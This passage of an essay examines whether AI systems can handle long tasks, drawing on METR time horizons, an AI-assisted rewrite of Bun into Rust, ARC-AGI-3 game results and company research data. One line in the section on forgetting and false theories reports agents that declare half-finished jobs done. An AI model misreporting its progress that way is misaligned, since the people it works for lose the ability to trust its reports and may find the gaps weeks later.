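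*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows from 12 hours to 40 in a little over six months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so measurements at the longest lengths are still uncertain.

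The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models by less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed far more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become 17 or 92 hours.

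Doublings of the time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose almost steadily. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

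A task's difficulty for a model depends on more than its length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The argument predicts that current systems will fall short on long tasks, and time horizons test that prediction. On software tasks that a program can score, the shortfall shrinks every few months. This doesn't refute premise 3, because the models learned from human writing before they practised anything by trial and error, and they can write plans as they work. METR's original tasks also don't test rare decisions or open-ended settings, since each came with clear instructions and an automatic check.

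### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some software projects are far larger than anything in METR's original set. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the Zig language to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The Zig program had about 535,000 lines. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's product.

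A person supplied the reason for the project. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Sumner as saying that he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes. Sumner traced the bugs to Bun's mixture of automatic and manual memory management and did not blame Zig. He chose Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors before a program runs. The old program also determined most of what the new one should do, so the agents mainly had to work out how to express existing behaviour in Rust.

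No single person could have checked the result line by line, since reading 535,000 lines in 11 eight-hour days would mean reading about 100 lines a minute. Willison describes trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find faults in finished work. A rewrite suits automatic checking because engineers can give the old and new programs the same input and compare the outputs.

The project is also a weaker test of the argument than its size suggests, because agents can translate many parts of a program separately, and under METR's rule separate pieces of work don't add up to one long task. The pieces of Bun do have to fit together, so the rewrite was a longer task than its longest part, but nobody has measured how much longer.

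The decision to rewrite Bun at all is more like the founder's choice between two engineers. It happens only once, its benefits and drawbacks will take years to appear, and nobody will see how the Zig version would have fared. Sumner made that decision, and the agents did the work that could be checked quickly.

### Games without instructions

Bun is a poor test of exploration because it involves a familiar programming language and a working original. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games published by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a much better test. Players get no instructions and few rewards along the way, so they have to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no language and require no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. About 500 members of the public tried them before release. Each person attempted about nine games in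 90 minutes, or around ten minutes per game.

The score depends on both finishing the games and how many actions a player uses compared with people. In spring 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In a run at the highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient with actions even after AI could finish the games.

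This result is relevant to Javed's criticism that current systems can't form new abstractions, learn models and plan with them. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game as it played. One of its notes, from a game it had never seen, sets out a plan in steps the model had defined itself: extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built a program for finding routes through a maze with guards, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would go. Another program checked these predictions against what happened in the game.

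So current systems now have some of what Javed asks for, at least inside a single game. Their abstractions last only as long as the notes or the conversation, and a game has nothing like the changing conditions that a founder faces. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and lack the complexity of the real world.

### Forgetting, false theories and unfinished work

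GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on what information it could retain. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
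| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did almost as well with no extra thinking as with the maximum when its reasoning was preserved, but with only its notes it lost more than a third of the score even at maximum effort. Writing good notes requires state abstraction, because the model must decide which features of the game will matter before it knows how the game will continue. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a task's horizon with how much text a model can take in at once, or with whether the system keeps information between steps. Here, changing only the memory, with the same model and games, changed the score by at least 36 points.

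Some failures on long tasks look like poor planning but result from lost information. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision or drift from the goal they were given. An agent that has forgotten why it chose a method may reverse that choice, even though the original plan was sound.

Other failures begin with a mistaken belief. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, along with the models' reasoning, and found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. They sometimes dropped a correct hypothesis and sometimes stuck to a wrong one. A false theory also harms exploration, since a player who believes a door is decoration won't look for the key. The player needs a reason to doubt the theory, and small random changes in action would rarely provide one.

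ARC Prize found that frontier models generally finish a game in about as many actions as a person would once they understand how it works, but tend to get lost if they don't. Misunderstanding the rules therefore hurts performance far more than clumsy execution does. This fits the idea of a decisive moment, although a mistaken belief may not correspond to any single step.

Chen and colleagues also describe agents that declare a half-finished job done. That error does little harm when tests run at the end and show the agent what is missing. Without tests, the agent stops, and a person may discover the gap weeks later.

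### Quick checks and late judgments

Some arithmetic shows how much a check can matter. Suppose a project has ten stages, and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If it has no way to notice a mistake, the whole project succeeds 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. Now suppose a perfect test follows each stage and the agent can make up to three attempts. Each stage then succeeds with probability

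1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

and the project succeeds 92% of the time. If the test misses half of the mistakes, the figure drops to about 30%.

The agent is equally skilled in all three cases, so the difference comes from the checks. A time horizon measured on tasks with good checks will overstate how long the same agent can work without them. Tests that look good may also be weak. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, the set of real bug reports, came from inadequate tests or from solutions the models had seen in training. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

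In November 2026, METR tested models' judgment directly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, the best rating was "clearly below the bar". So models are improving at this kind of work as well, but METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

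Results were similar on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks.

METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its result in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

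The largest reported gap comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI found in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents do worse on the company's own research tasks, assigned by its employees, than on METR's original tasks. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to calculate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours.

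Naam's ratios compare figures that differ in more than task difficulty. He got the longer figures by converting each model's score on Epoch's index into a time horizon, not from METR measurements of the same models. The human working times may also not be comparable. METR's professionals start each task without background, so a task that takes them two hours might take much less time for someone who knows the project. A company's estimate for its own staff might therefore be shorter than METR's for the same task.

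Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter had no solution, no model could succeed more than 75% of the time, so the 80% horizon would be zero however good the model was. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because a person has completed them.

Yet these objections would have to account for a factor of more than 30, and they don't explain Naam's finding that the gap roughly tripled between June and October 2026. Success on checkable tasks therefore seems to predict the direction of progress on other work, but it is a poor guide to the level of performance, and perhaps to the speed of progress.

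Both training and measurement contribute to this. Developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can score the result, as in mathematics and coding, but it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Chen and colleagues add that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as a task gets longer. This fits premise 3, since trial and error should do worst when results are late and unclear. But METR's researchers could reject model-designed evaluations soon after reading them, so those failures reflected poor judgment at the time, not a failure to learn from a late result.

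### Whether people need practice at long tasks

Some observers argue that people can take on projects much longer than any they have done before and adapt as they go, while AI systems are reliable only at about the task lengths they were trained on. If so, each increase in the length of task AI systems can handle would require new, longer training tasks, and nobody could supply enough projects that take years.

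The usual reply is that people need practice too. Good researchers have generally completed a few projects of similar length, and university students who have written only three-paragraph essays often struggle with their first long paper. On this view, people learn long tasks from a few examples because they learn all tasks that way, whatever their length.

Those who think people and AI systems do differ answer that people also learn during the task. A third-year doctoral student draws on two years of work on the same project, while an AI system that learns slowly from experience gains less from its first months. Others think evolution gave people an instinct for pursuing distant goals, which models cannot easily learn from text because few texts record long projects decision by decision. However, some expect that reinforcement learning could make up for this if developers could generate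 suitable practice tasks automatically.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people needed, so slow learning from new experience no longer looks like a general weakness of AI systems. But the games take people ten minutes, and a model can keep what it learns from one in its notes or conversation. A research project produces far more information than either can hold, and lessons from its early stages may not matter again for a year.

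A direct test of whether planning skill carries over to longer tasks would compare the tasks a model completes with the longest ones it practised in training. Suppose its longest practice task took people eight hours. If it finished week-long tasks about as often as people with no experience of such tasks, its planning skill would have carried over. If its success rate fell sharply just beyond eight hours, the growth in time horizons would owe more to practice on longer tasks.
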